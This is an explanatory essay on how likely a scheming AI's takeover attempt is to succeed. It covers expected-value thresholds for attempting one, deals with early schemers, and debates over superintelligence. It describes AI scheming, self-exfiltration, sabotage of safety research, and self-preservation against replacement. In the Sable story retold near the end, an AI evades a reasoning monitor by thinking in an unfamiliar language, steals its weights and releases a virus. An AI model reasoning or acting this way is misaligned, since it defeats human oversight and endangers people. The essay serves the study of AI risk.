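# How likely a takeover attempt by a scheming AI is to succeed

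## What counts as a takeover attempt and as success

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems take control of the world from humans and keep it. In Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra describes it as "a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems". Philosophers and AI researchers take the possibility seriously because some leading companies openly aim to build AI that matches people at most mental work, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee what such a system will pursue. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the arguments, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini find that a few writers expect human extinction by default, others think catastrophe is unlikely but worth guarding against, and still others doubt that the risk is worth guarding against.

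Much of this dispute concerns whether an AI would want power. Writers have paid less attention to what happens once it tries to take power, whether it succeeds or fails. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the classic case for worry depends very heavily on the assumption that some AIs could take over easily and by many different routes. Under that assumption, there is little reason to ask what the AI would lose if its attempt failed, and people who make the classic arguments rarely do.

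### Scheming, attempting, succeeding

A scheming AI hides aims its developers would reject and behaves well in order to gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses the word slightly more narrowly, for an AI that performs well in training specifically so that it, or other AIs, can have power afterwards. A politician does something similar when he pretends to care about a voter's pet issue in order to win office. Suppose a company asks a new model whether it would accept being replaced by a successor. The model has an aim that replacement would frustrate, and it works out that an honest answer would lead to retraining, so it says yes. A model that flatters users only because flattery earns high ratings also misleads people, but it isn't scheming, because it isn't seeking power.

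A takeover attempt is an action an AI chooses partly because it expects the action to help it, or AIs allied with it, take control from humans. Suppose a model writing security software for its developer plants a flaw that will let its copies seize the company's servers. This is a takeover attempt if the model plants the flaw as a first step towards taking control from humans, but not if it only wants to avoid retraining, though that may still be alarming. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* also requires that the AI choose its plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead to takeover.

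The definition leaves out accidents. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes ways people could lose control without an adversary. They might come to depend on AI so completely that they could no longer agree to switch it off, or AI systems might interact too fast for anyone to intervene. People could lose a great deal this way, perhaps everything, but no AI would have attempted a takeover, so these cases are not evidence about how often attempts succeed.

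A takeover succeeds when humans suffer a lasting loss of control over what happens to them, even if they survive. It would count as a success if AI systems ran the power stations, the chip factories and a large robot army, while several billion people lived on, fed and mostly unharmed, but could not change what the AIs did next by voting, striking or going to war. In his Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky uses a stricter standard, where "defeat" means that all of us could be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained.

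A takeover succeeds "lastingly", in the sense used here, only if people cannot regain control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also counts cases where regaining control would be extremely costly as loss of control, and Gruetzemacher bases a scheme of emergency planning on the difference between the costly and the impossible cases. If governments stop a rogue AI by cutting the power to half a continent, the attempt has failed, however many people die in the blackout. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses a looser phrase, "no clear path to regaining control", which would include some cases where people eventually regain it.

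### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

The phrase "loss of control" is too broad to be useful for estimating odds. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the definitions in use and found no agreement even on whether people could regain control once they had lost it. The paper's own scale grades events by severity and persistence, from "deviation" up to "strict" loss of control, for which its example is human extinction. It excludes the disempowerment of living people as too uncertain, but a successful takeover consists of exactly that. It helps to distinguish four outcomes.

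The mildest is escape from the developer's computers. An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, and it escapes if it gets a copy of them running on a machine the developer does not control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied what researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights to new servers. Some schemers might want only to escape. Carlsmith considers the case of a model that is content to roam the internet while humans still run the world, and writes that escape "could be easy, but takeover quite difficult".

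Another level of success is holding out against removal, which requires an escaped AI to pay for computing power, get past identity checks and survive the search for it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines loss of control at about this level, as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An AI could achieve this and still be far from ruling anyone. Gruetzemacher lists five things an AI needs to operate globally: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Some of these would be enough for it to survive in one region. It might also leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start again when the authorities relax.

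Human disempowerment is the successful takeover, and human extinction is a further outcome. Each of the four has its own probability, and some can happen without the one before. Karnofsky points out that AIs might never need to leave the company's servers, because they could use them as a headquarters while appearing to work hard for the company. A failed takeover attempt could also kill a great many people.

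### How many people a takeover would kill

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt tried to estimate the gap between the last two outcomes. He assumes that AIs that go egregiously against their developers' intentions have seized effectively all power, excluding power they acquire through deals with humans if they largely keep those deals. He guesses that, averaged over all the ways things might go, about 50% of the people then alive die, and that literal extinction is about 25% likely.

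In Greenblatt's estimate, most of the extinction risk comes from industrial expansion. AIs with total power and no interest in people would boil the oceans or take the planet apart for materials as they expanded, and everyone would die. Greenblatt thinks sparing people would probably slow the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so even a faint preference for keeping humans alive might be enough. He puts the chance of such a preference at perhaps 85%, and the chance that it still fails to help at around 20%, for example because the AI is impatient or in a race with other AIs. After some adjustments, he arrives at a 15% chance of extinction by this route. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want people dead and about 5% for killing during the takeover, for a total of roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects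 about 35% of people to die, which adds about 26% (0.75 × 0.35) to the expected share of people killed and brings it to about one half.

Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. One reader replied that AIs were no more than 10–15% likely to care even a little about us. If that is right, and Greenblatt is right about what indifferent AIs would do, extinction would be the normal result of a takeover. The two can disagree this sharply about extinction and still agree about who would win, because extinction depends largely on what the winners want. The chance that a takeover succeeds and the chance that it causes extinction may even move in opposite directions. Greenblatt suspects that weaker AIs would be more likely to kill a large share of humanity, since they would have more trouble securing victory without doing so.

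### The place of success in the chain

A conditional probability is the chance that one thing happens given that another has happened. If an AI has a 1 in 10 chance of attempting a takeover, and half of such attempts would succeed, the chance of success given an attempt is 1 in 2, and the overall chance of a takeover is 1 in 20.

The success probability, as the term is used here, is always conditional in this way: it is the chance that an attempt ends in a successful takeover, given that an AI makes it. It is the last of four links. An AI schemes, it gets an opportunity, it makes an attempt, and it succeeds:

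P(takeover) = P(schemes) × P(opportunity, given scheming) × P(attempt, given both) × P(success, given the attempt)

Carlsmith puts the first link at roughly 25% for a somewhat-better-than-human AI trained with ordinary methods. With made-up values of 80%, 50% and 50% for the other three links, the product of all four is 5%. Two people who say "5%" and "50%" may therefore hold the same view but be answering different questions.

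Opportunity is a separate link because a schemer may never get one. Carlsmith imagines three generations of a company's models, of which only the third could escape. The first gains nothing by scheming and waiting unless the third happens to share its goals or it can influence the third's goals. Opportunity also depends on how an AI is deployed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that an AI with access to cloud computing has chances to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

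The links also depend on one another. An AI that can choose its moment will tend to wait for good odds, which raises the success rate among the attempts that occur. But it can misjudge those odds, and a deluded AI might try something hopeless. The success probability in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* is the AI's own estimate, which Carlsmith assumes is decently calibrated, but the true chance is what matters to everyone else.

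### One attempt and many

Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success. Most attempts then fail. But if AIs make ten of them, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In general, for attempts with success probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each taken given that the earlier ones failed, the chance that some attempt eventually succeeds is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

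There is no reason to expect p to stay the same from one attempt to the next. A failed attempt may teach the defenders something, or frighten governments into halting the construction of such systems, which would end the series. Or the next AI may be much more capable. *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a commentary on a book that predicts human extinction from advanced AI, allows that an AI might attempt a takeover with only a 10% chance of success because it expects more powerful AIs to come along later and this looks like its best shot. The commentary contrasts this with an AI that has a 95% or better chance of winning. If three attempts at 10% came before one at 95%, the chance of an eventual takeover would be 1 − 0.9³ × 0.05, or about 96%, even though each of the first three would have a 90% chance of failing. So one person can say that most attempts will fail and another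 that takeover is nearly certain without contradicting each other.

Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" means a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, Carlsmith extends the idea from one AI acting alone to groups that coordinate, and then to AIs that each try to take power without coordinating, over a short or long period, until nearly all humans are disempowered. In the uncoordinated cases, there is no single attempt to assess, because humans could lose even if every AI's bid fell short on its own.

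### What moves the odds

A single attempt is much more likely to succeed when the capability margin is wide. This margin is how far the attacking AI exceeds its human and AI defenders in the skills that decide the conflict. It may be slight for a human-level AI, which can do roughly what a skilled person working remotely at a computer can. It may be enormous for a superintelligence, which exceeds every human at almost every mental task.

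Software is easy to copy, and Karnofsky argues that a large enough population of AIs could overpower civilisation if they coordinated, even if each were only as capable as a human. Bales and colleagues add that people might hand power to AI, for example by letting it run military drones. Weapons and cyberattacks improve an AI's chances to the extent that it can use them. Human collaborators also help, because they can rent servers and buy property in their own names, though each one might reveal the plan.

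An attacking AI's dependence on the physical world lowers its odds of success. Until AI systems are self-sufficient, meaning they can maintain and expand their power supply, chips and machines without human labour, they would destroy themselves by killing or alienating the workforce. Early detection and a working way to shut the AIs down lower the odds further, and Gruetzemacher expects credible preparations to deter some attempts by making a takeover harder to plan. AIs that stay loyal and defend humans during an attempt narrow the attacker's capability margin over the defenders.

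It is harder to tell whether rival AIs make a takeover attempt more or less likely to succeed. In a multipolar world, where several AI systems or groups of them hold comparable power and want different things, a rival might expose an attempt because it doesn't want the other AI in control. Or it might collude, meaning cooperate with other AI systems against the humans they are supposed to serve, to get a share of the power.

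## When a scheming AI would choose to act

A scheming AI's chance of success depends on who chooses when it acts, as well as on how strong it is. The same AI might have a 5% chance of taking over in March and an 80% chance in December, if its developer gives it more computing power and puts it in charge of the company's network security in the meantime. The AI will probably wait until December if it can, and will probably fail if it has to act in March.

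### The attempt threshold

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at W, a failed attempt at F and making no attempt at S, and believes that an attempt would succeed with probability p. On average, an attempt is worth pW + (1 − p)F to it. If it maximises expected value, it acts when this exceeds S, which means when

p > (S − F)/(W − F)

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at W = 100 and a failed attempt at F = 0. If it finds life under human control fairly satisfactory and values making no attempt at S = 60, it acts only if it thinks its chance of success is better than 60%. If its developer is about to replace it with a model that has different goals, S might fall to 5, and the AI would then act on any chance above 5%. It would accept the lower chance because it has much less to lose, even though it is no stronger and wants power no more than before.

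The threshold also depends on how bad failure would be for the AI. After a failed attempt, humans might track down and retrain every other AI with the same goals. If that lowers F, the value of failure, to −50, the thresholds rise from 60% to 73% and from 5% to 37%.

### Carlsmith's framework

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* splits the AI's decision into five factors. The AI compares its favourite takeover plan with its "best benign alternative", the best thing it can do without trying to take over. The first factor is its satisfaction with that alternative, which is S. The second is its ambition, or how much it values the world it would control after winning. The third is its inhibition, or how much it dislikes what it would have to do to win, such as lying or killing. Ambition and inhibition together determine W. The last two factors are the AI's estimate of its chance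 of success and its aversion to a failed takeover, which corresponds to F.

How much an AI wants to take over depends on what kind of takeover is available to it. Carlsmith gives the example of a person who would gladly rule a peaceful, flourishing kingdom, but who could only get it by nuking it. That person may not want to rule what is left, even if they have no moral objection to the bombing. An AI would also gain less from a takeover if it had to share power with other AIs.

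If takeover is as easy as the classic argument assumes, F doesn't matter and the AI acts whenever W is even slightly greater than S. In Nick Bostrom's example, an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. The extra certainty is worth almost nothing to the AI, so S might be 99.9 when W is 100. If takeover could fail and F were 0, the AI would need a chance of success above 99.9%. Carlsmith notes that even a 1% risk of humans shutting the AI down and destroying its paperclip would make the plan less appealing. A weaker AI also has fewer routes to power, so it may not find one that avoids everything it is reluctant to do.

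Much of the disagreement is about S. In a reply to Carlsmith's essay, Matthew Barnett argues that even an AI with alien goals might do better by acting lawfully. It could campaign for the right to sell its own labour, grow rich and buy many paperclips. A war would be expensive, other AIs might fight against it, and the AI could be shut down if it lost. Barnett adds that people rarely try to conquer the world, even though most don't share one another's values. His argument covers only violent or unlawful takeovers. Another reader guessed that AIs would value the best benign alternative at close to zero, because their goals would hardly overlap with ours and we couldn't credibly promise them a share of the future. If that is right, and failure is no worse than obedience, the threshold is also close to zero.

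### Why a patient AI would usually win

An AI that makes no attempt today may still be able to make one later, and S includes the value of that option. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of succeeding now and expects a 90% chance in a year, with a 20% risk that its developer retrains or deletes it first. If nothing else about the year matters to it, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72 and acting now is worth 30, so it waits. If the risk of retraining or deletion is 80%, waiting is worth only 18, so it acts now.

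An AI is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds about 70% of the time when it estimates a 70% chance of success. If well-calibrated AIs act only when they put their chance above 60%, they will succeed in more than 60% of their attempts. This is a reason to expect few failures, because a schemer under little pressure to act soon will wait until it is likely to win.

The argument is strongest for superintelligence. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." A warning shot here is a failed or limited attack that alerts people to the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares think a disaster that could serve as a warning would almost necessarily come from a much less intelligent AI. Even if they are right, weaker systems could still make many failed attempts.

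Even a well-calibrated AI may fail in most of its attempts if it has no decent alternative to attempting a takeover, because it may then accept a low chance of success. An AI willing to act at any chance above 5% can correctly estimate its chance at 10%, act rationally and still fail nine times out of ten.

### Reasons to act early

The most obvious reason for a scheming AI to act early is that it may soon lose the chance. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) discusses AIs that have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future and should expect more capable models to replace them. In its fictional example, set in March 2028, a scheming model called CoCo-Q has largely automated software engineering at an AI company. It finds security holes in its data centre but no plan worth the risk of getting caught. It sabotages some safety research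 but never attempts a takeover. The arrival of its successor, CoCo-R, in December eventually leads to a takeover attempt.

An AI facing replacement may still not attempt a takeover, even though it has so little to lose. Like the first of Carlsmith's three generations of models, it may hope that a successor will share its goals, by chance or through tampering, or will reward it for having helped. Redwood Research doubts that any of these is a good bet. Training could produce many different goals, the AI can't bargain with a successor that doesn't exist yet, and if the company failed to give the AI the goals it wanted, it's unclear why the AI would do better in secret. Still, if the AI's own chance of success is below 1%, even S = 2 is enough to keep it from trying. Replacement seems more likely to provoke attempts from AIs with a chance of, say, 10% or 30%, which is too high to give up even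 though the attempt would probably fail.

Retraining creates the same pressure if it would change the AI's goals, unless the AI can protect them. An AI also has reason to hurry if it thinks a rival AI might seize control first, because its S would then fall to whatever the rival left it.

Uneven abilities can also lead to early attempts. An AI might write better malware than any human but be poor at predicting how an army or a power company would respond. It could then start a takeover before it had the judgement to see that it would fail. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, titotal (2024) criticizes writers on existential risk for concentrating on the best possible AI and neglecting the buggy ones that may come first. titotal claims in the subtitle that faulty AI "could guarantee" warning shots, which is stronger than anyone can establish in advance, but labels the whole argument as speculation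 about technology that doesn't exist yet.

### When only the overconfident act

Suppose a hundred AIs would each have a 5% chance of success if they attempted a takeover, and each will attempt one only if it thinks its chance is at least 60%. Ninety of them estimate their chance correctly and do nothing. The other ten estimate it at 70% and make an attempt. Those attempts succeed 5% of the time. The hundred AIs may be quite good judges on average, but only those that overestimate their chances act. Similarly, the bidder who most overestimates the value of an oil field tends to win the auction and lose money.

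If ten weak AIs each make an independent attempt with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. If ten much stronger AIs that correctly put their chance at 90% also make attempts, on average just under half of the twenty attempts succeed. The overall success rate depends heavily on the mix of strong AIs and weak ones that overestimate their chances. A string of failures by the weak AIs would also be poor evidence about how the strong ones would do.

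Experienced bidders lower their bids to allow for the winner's curse, and a capable AI could likewise lower its estimate of its chance of success. An AI good enough to have a real chance may also be good at judging that chance, in which case nearly all misjudged attempts would come from weak AIs. But these two skills don't have to develop together. Developers can train an AI on millions of coding problems without giving it any practice at estimating its odds against the world's governments.

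### A model in which the AI cannot fail

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when an AI would seize control in order to avoid being shut down. The AI receives a reward r in each time step while it runs. It multiplies the value of future rewards by γ for each step it has to wait for them, and humans shut it down with probability h per step. If it cooperates for ever, its expected reward is

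r/(1 − γ(1 − h))

If it confronts humans at once, it pays a one-off cost C and then runs safely for ever, which is worth

γr/(1 − γ) − C

Suppose an AI receives a reward of r = 1 per step, has a discount factor of γ = 0.99, and faces a shutdown risk of h = 1% per step if it cooperates. Cooperation is then worth 50.25 and confrontation is worth 99 − C, where C is the reward the AI loses by fighting. The AI therefore confronts humans if C is less than 48.75, or almost 49 steps' worth of reward. A less patient AI, with γ = 0.9 and h = 10%, would confront them only if C were less than about 3.7.

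Saklakov assumes, to keep the analysis simple, that confrontation always succeeds. Suppose it can fail, that failure leaves the AI with nothing, and that fighting itself doesn't reduce the AI's payoff. For the patient AI, winning is then worth W = 99, failing F = 0 and cooperating S = 50.25, so it will fight only if its chance of success is above about 51%. If humans raise the risk of shutdown to 10% per step, cooperation is worth only about 9.2, and the AI will fight if its chance of success is above about 9%. A greater risk of shutdown can therefore lead the AI to attempt a takeover that it would otherwise have considered too likely to fail.

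The possibility of failure also changes when a scheming AI should act. In Saklakov's model, the AI should confront humans immediately or never, because waiting can't improve its chances. Saklakov notes in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if waiting could improve them. With the same numbers but a chance of failure, an AI with a 60% chance of success now would do better to wait one step if that raised its chance to just 60.2%. An AI that expects to grow stronger may therefore wait many steps after Saklakov's AI would have attacked.

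Saklakov's most pessimistic result depends on the same assumption. If the AI loses nothing by confronting humans, there can be no stable peace, because humans who understand its incentives will try to shut it down first. But if its chance of winning were 40%, confrontation would be worth 39.6 to it, less than the 50.25 it gets by cooperating. Humans could then live alongside a misaligned AI while knowing exactly what its goals were. Saklakov acknowledges that institutional controls could make this possible if they made defeat likely or made the AI lose enough even in victory.

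### War as a failure to bargain

Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), observes that most conflicts don't end in war, because war destroys things both sides want. He applies the bargaining model of war, a standard tool in international relations, to AIs with roughly human-level power. In the model, the AI and humanity divide resources worth 1. A war destroys a fraction d, and the winner takes the rest. If the AI's chance of victory is p, war is worth p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to humanity.

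With even odds and d = 0.2, war is worth 0.4 to each side. Any division that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves both sides at least as well off as fighting would. This model already includes the possibility of failure. In the terms used above, W = 0.8, F = 0 and S is the AI's peacetime share, so an AI with a share of 0.4 fights only if its chance of success exceeds 50%. If it couldn't fail, it would want a share of at least 0.8 to keep the peace.

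Bargaining can break down when the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI gives itself a 70% chance and humans give themselves 90%. The AI will accept no less than 0.56 and humans no less than 0.72, which adds up to 1.28, but there is only 1 to share. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is unusually likely because test scores don't translate into odds of victory, there has never been an AI–human war, and AI systems often behave unpredictably in new settings. He also expects many people to think of AIs as docile and to put humanity's chance of victory at 100%. An overconfident AI will tend to start wars that it loses, while overconfident humans may refuse a reasonable settlement with an AI that then wins.

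Another cause of war is an expected shift in power. Humans who expect AI to become much stronger have a reason to attack while they still can, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. An AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first, perhaps well before its odds are as good as it would like. Some compromises would themselves shift power. For example, an AI that agreed to keep an off-switch would become weaker and so have less leverage in later negotiations.

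Goldstein excludes AIs that are vastly stronger than humans from the model, because such an AI would lose hardly anything in a conflict, much as people lose hardly anything when they step on an anthill. The model also fits an AI that openly opposes humans better than one that is still pretending to be loyal, because humans can't offer terms to an opponent they don't know they have.

### Whether deals or better treatment would help

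An AI company could try to raise S by paying its AIs not to rebel. Redwood Research imagines donations to a foundation that represents the AI's interests, with most of the money held back until humans can check that the AI kept its side of the deal. In return, the AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging research and point out security holes. Early schemers might accept modest terms. If W = 100, F = 0 and the AI's chance of success is 1%, an attempt is worth only 1. An offer worth 5 would be better, even if the AI thought humans had only a 40% chance of honouring it.

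Stronger AIs would cost much more. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers an AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe that values resources linearly, so that twice as much is twice as good. Humans would have to offer it more than half the universe. Forethought therefore proposes training AIs to be risk-averse, meaning that each additional dollar matters less to them than the last. In its main example, an AI with wealth of w dollars has utility

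u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The AI's utility never exceeds 1, however rich it becomes. A payment of $394 gives it a utility of about 0.98. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will pay, the offer is worth about 0.5 to it, as much as a 50% chance of controlling everything. Spread over time, the payment comes to roughly 10 cents a day. An AI 10,000 times less risk-averse would need about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which might still be an affordable wage for a very capable worker.

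The figures depend on developers being able to give AIs this attitude to risk, and Forethought only sketches how they might do it. Even then, a risk-averse AI of this kind won't cooperate, however large the payment, unless it thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win. Forethought accepts that an AI almost certain of victory might rebel anyway.

Carlsmith, in a later essay on shaping AI incentives, agrees that rewards do little when an AI is too dominant. He adds that a reward must improve the AI's best peaceful option by more than it improves its best hostile one. Money might fail this test because the AI could spend it on servers for a takeover attempt, so he suggests paying only for cooperation that humans can verify. He is more hopeful about appealing to desires that are short-term or easily satisfied than to long-term, insatiable ones, but he thinks the insatiable ones are the most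 likely to drive an AI to seek power.

A schemer would also have to reveal itself before it could be paid for confessing, and humans might use the confession against it. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests telling even aligned AIs to negotiate as if they were misaligned, so that negotiating doesn't reveal which AIs are misaligned. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* raises more basic doubts about whether AI models truly want anything, and whether the other party to a deal is a single conversation or something longer-lasting. Some researchers reply that it doesn't matter whether the models want anything if payment changes what they do.

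A schemer could benefit from better treatment without having to confess to scheming. Goldstein argues that enslaving AIs would give them a powerful incentive to start a civil war. He suggests giving them property and contract rights so that they gain more from peace. The effect on a particular schemer would depend on whether it valued what it could obtain with those rights.

Raising S prevents the least promising attempts first. Suppose an AI is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of success, and knows which. With a threshold of 5%, it always makes an attempt and succeeds half the time. With a threshold of 60%, it acts only when its chance is 90%. The success rate among attempts rises from 50% to 90%, while the overall chance of a takeover falls only from 50% to 45%. The overall chance could fall much further if an AI with a 10% chance also helped humans stop one with a 90% chance,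 and Redwood Research mainly hopes to buy that help.

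## How far superior intelligence decides a conflict

Even if a scheming AI waits for good odds, its chance of success depends heavily on how much more capable it is than the defenders. Some writers think an AI much more intelligent than everyone else would win almost regardless of humans' advantages. Others think intelligence is only one factor in who wins a conflict, and often not the main one.

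### Bostrom's superpowers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that humans have slightly better mental faculties than other species, which let them pass on what they learn and come to dominate the planet. He infers that a mind far better than ours would be extremely powerful.

*Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the book *Superintelligence*, lists six skills that would matter most to an AI trying to take control. Intelligence amplification would let it improve its own mind, and strategizing would help it reach distant goals against opposition. Social manipulation would win it supporters and help it escape human control. It could use hacking to steal money, hardware and infrastructure, technology research to develop weapons and surveillance, and economic productivity to earn the money to pay for the rest.

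Bostrom counts one of these skills as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. To have a hacking superpower, an AI would have to outdo every security agency, software company and criminal gang put together, not just the best living hacker. An AI that met this standard in several skills could hardly lose, because by definition it would exceed the combined abilities of all its opponents in those skills. But a superintelligence might not meet the standard, since it could be more capable than any individual human and still less capable than all of humanity together.

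An AI might not need all six skills at the start. In the guide's discussion thread, one reader argues that a superhuman manipulator could persuade AI researchers to make it smarter, and that a superhuman hacker or entrepreneur could get enough money to hire them. If each skill can be used to acquire the others, an AI that starts with only some of them could still gain a decisive strategic advantage. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs Bostrom's claim as one about "cognitive and physical means" to bring everything on earth under the AI's control, but the list of six covers only the cognitive means.

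Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a superintelligence as perhaps as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. They report worries that advanced AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could thwart such schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If he is right, even an AI that far ahead of us might not find the submarines.

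### The cavalry regiment of 1825

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the most confident case that humans would lose. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, quotes their comparison of humans at war with a superintelligent AI to "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military".

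One of their reasons is speed. The switches in a computer chip flip far faster than neurons fire, so a machine could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person. At a thousand times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Another reason is that a superintelligence could use parts of physics or biology that humans don't yet understand, just as the cavalry wouldn't understand a radio. It could also remember far more, copy itself in minutes and avoid some irrational human habits.

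Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to win, though they don't claim to know how. We can likewise predict that Stockfish, a strong chess program, will beat a human without being able to predict its moves. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think that even an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" would defeat us. It would work around the clock and produce coordinated copies of itself almost instantly, whereas a human takes about twenty years to grow up.

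The cavalry comparison doesn't support that stronger claim very well. A modern army beats the regiment because it has aircraft, artillery and a supply chain that took generations to build, and a newly trained AI has none of these. The comparison is a guide to what would happen after an AI had turned its intelligence into better technology, and much of the disagreement is about whether it would get that far.

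In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Kelsey Piper disputes other parts of the book but accepts that a true superintelligence would win. She compares us to a five-year-old who denies touching the superglue, without realising that the glue on the floor and on his hands proves he did. He can't tell which clues an adult will notice, so his plans fail in ways he can't foresee. Piper adds that even if security experts designed a perfect prison for a superintelligence, people probably wouldn't follow the plan, since they already run AI output on their own computers without checking it.

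Besides planning, parents have the advantages of owning the house, holding the money and weighing about four times as much as the child, so it's hard to say how much of their success comes from intelligence. Piper's agreement is conditional. She guesses that the leading companies' current projects will produce AIs that are superintelligent in some respects but far from generally superintelligent.

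### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares spend three chapters on a story in which an AI called Sable takes over the world. Scott Alexander retells it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. A company called DeepAI trains Sable, which becomes much smarter when it runs on more chips at once. To test this, the company runs Sable on all its chips and gives it some famously hard math problems. DeepAI has forbidden Sable to improve itself, and a smaller AI monitors its reasoning for violations. But Sable drifts into thinking in an unfamiliar language, in which it plans to improve itself and disable the monitoring. Kraus observes that more cautious researchers would have treated the strange language as a warning sign, and the story could have ended there.

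DeepAI plans to release only a much weaker version to the public. Sable knows how the company trains its models, and it finds a way to pass its desire to escape on to the public version, along with instructions. Serious safety testing might have exposed the plan, but neither DeepAI nor the hundreds of companies that adopt the product early do any.

After the release, the least closely watched copies contact one another. Some steal Sable's weights from DeepAI, which better security might have prevented. Others steal cryptocurrency and rent computers, and soon a large copy is running with nobody monitoring it. Intelligence agencies notice Sable's cyberattacks but blame human hackers. Kraus finds this mistake hard to believe in a world that already has AI this capable.

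Sable acquires robot factories and biological laboratories, and it sabotages DeepAI's competitors. It still needs people to maintain its data centres, so it doesn't kill everyone. It also puts off making itself superintelligent, because it can't be sure the result would share its goals. It releases a virus that feels like a light cold and causes an average of twelve kinds of cancer a month later. Stricter controls on laboratories might have stopped this. The desperate survivors give Sable vast computing power to look for cures and put AI to work throughout the economy. The plague lasts for years, and nobody suspects that an AI caused it. Eventually Sable works out how to improve itself safely, becomes superintelligent and no longer needs humans.

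Sable takes most of its actions before it becomes superintelligent, and it succeeds partly because its opponents miss at least six opportunities to stop it: the strange language, the untested release, the stolen weights, the cyberattacks, the laboratories and the plague. If it had an 80% chance of getting past each one, and these chances were independent, its chance of getting past all six would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

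That figure is unfair to Yudkowsky and Soares, who offer the story only as an example and think that a sufficiently clever AI would have many routes. If Sable had two independent ways past each obstacle, each with an 80% chance of working, it would get past each obstacle 96% of the time and past all six about 78% of the time. But a failed first try at stealing the weights would probably put DeepAI on guard and make the second try harder. The 80% is invented, so the calculation only illustrates how much the AI's chances depend on whether it can recover from its mistakes.

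Alexander instead objects to the technique that makes Sable suddenly smarter, which he thinks is a convenient invention. It replaces a world in which many competing AIs improve over several years with one in which a single AI abruptly becomes dangerous. He has argued with Yudkowsky and Soares about this before and still doesn't understand why they expect such a sudden jump. But he doesn't conclude that humans would win. He helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which people gradually hand a misaligned AI control of the economy because it makes economic sense. An AI in that position wouldn't need to steal cryptocurrency or start a plague, so several of Sable's six obstacles would disappear.

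### Whether intelligence brings power

Kraus's main objection to the story is that "intelligence is not the same as power". Timothy Lee develops the point in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped to build the atomic bomb, and Alan Turing helped to break German codes, but none of them gained much political power. Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman benefited instead, because only governments could enrich the uranium and intercept the messages. Lee writes that a rogue AI would likewise start with "a massive material disadvantage" against governments and large corporations.

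Fermi and Turing weren't trying to seize power, so their careers are weak evidence about what happens when very clever people try to. The point about uranium is more persuasive, because knowing how to build a bomb was of little use without an industry to build it.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, finds little broader evidence that the more intelligent end up in charge. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. Elected politicians are only slightly more intelligent than the people who elect them, and elephants don't rule gnats despite being much more intelligent.

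Grace anticipates the reply that humans are too alike in intelligence for comparisons among them to reveal anything about a mind far outside the human range, but doubts that the range is so narrow. In chess, the gap between the best and worst players is about 2,000 rating points, while the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random may be anywhere from 400 to 2,800. These are rough guesses and concern only chess, but they suggest that human ability can vary widely. A superintelligence might still be much further above the best humans than they are above the worst.

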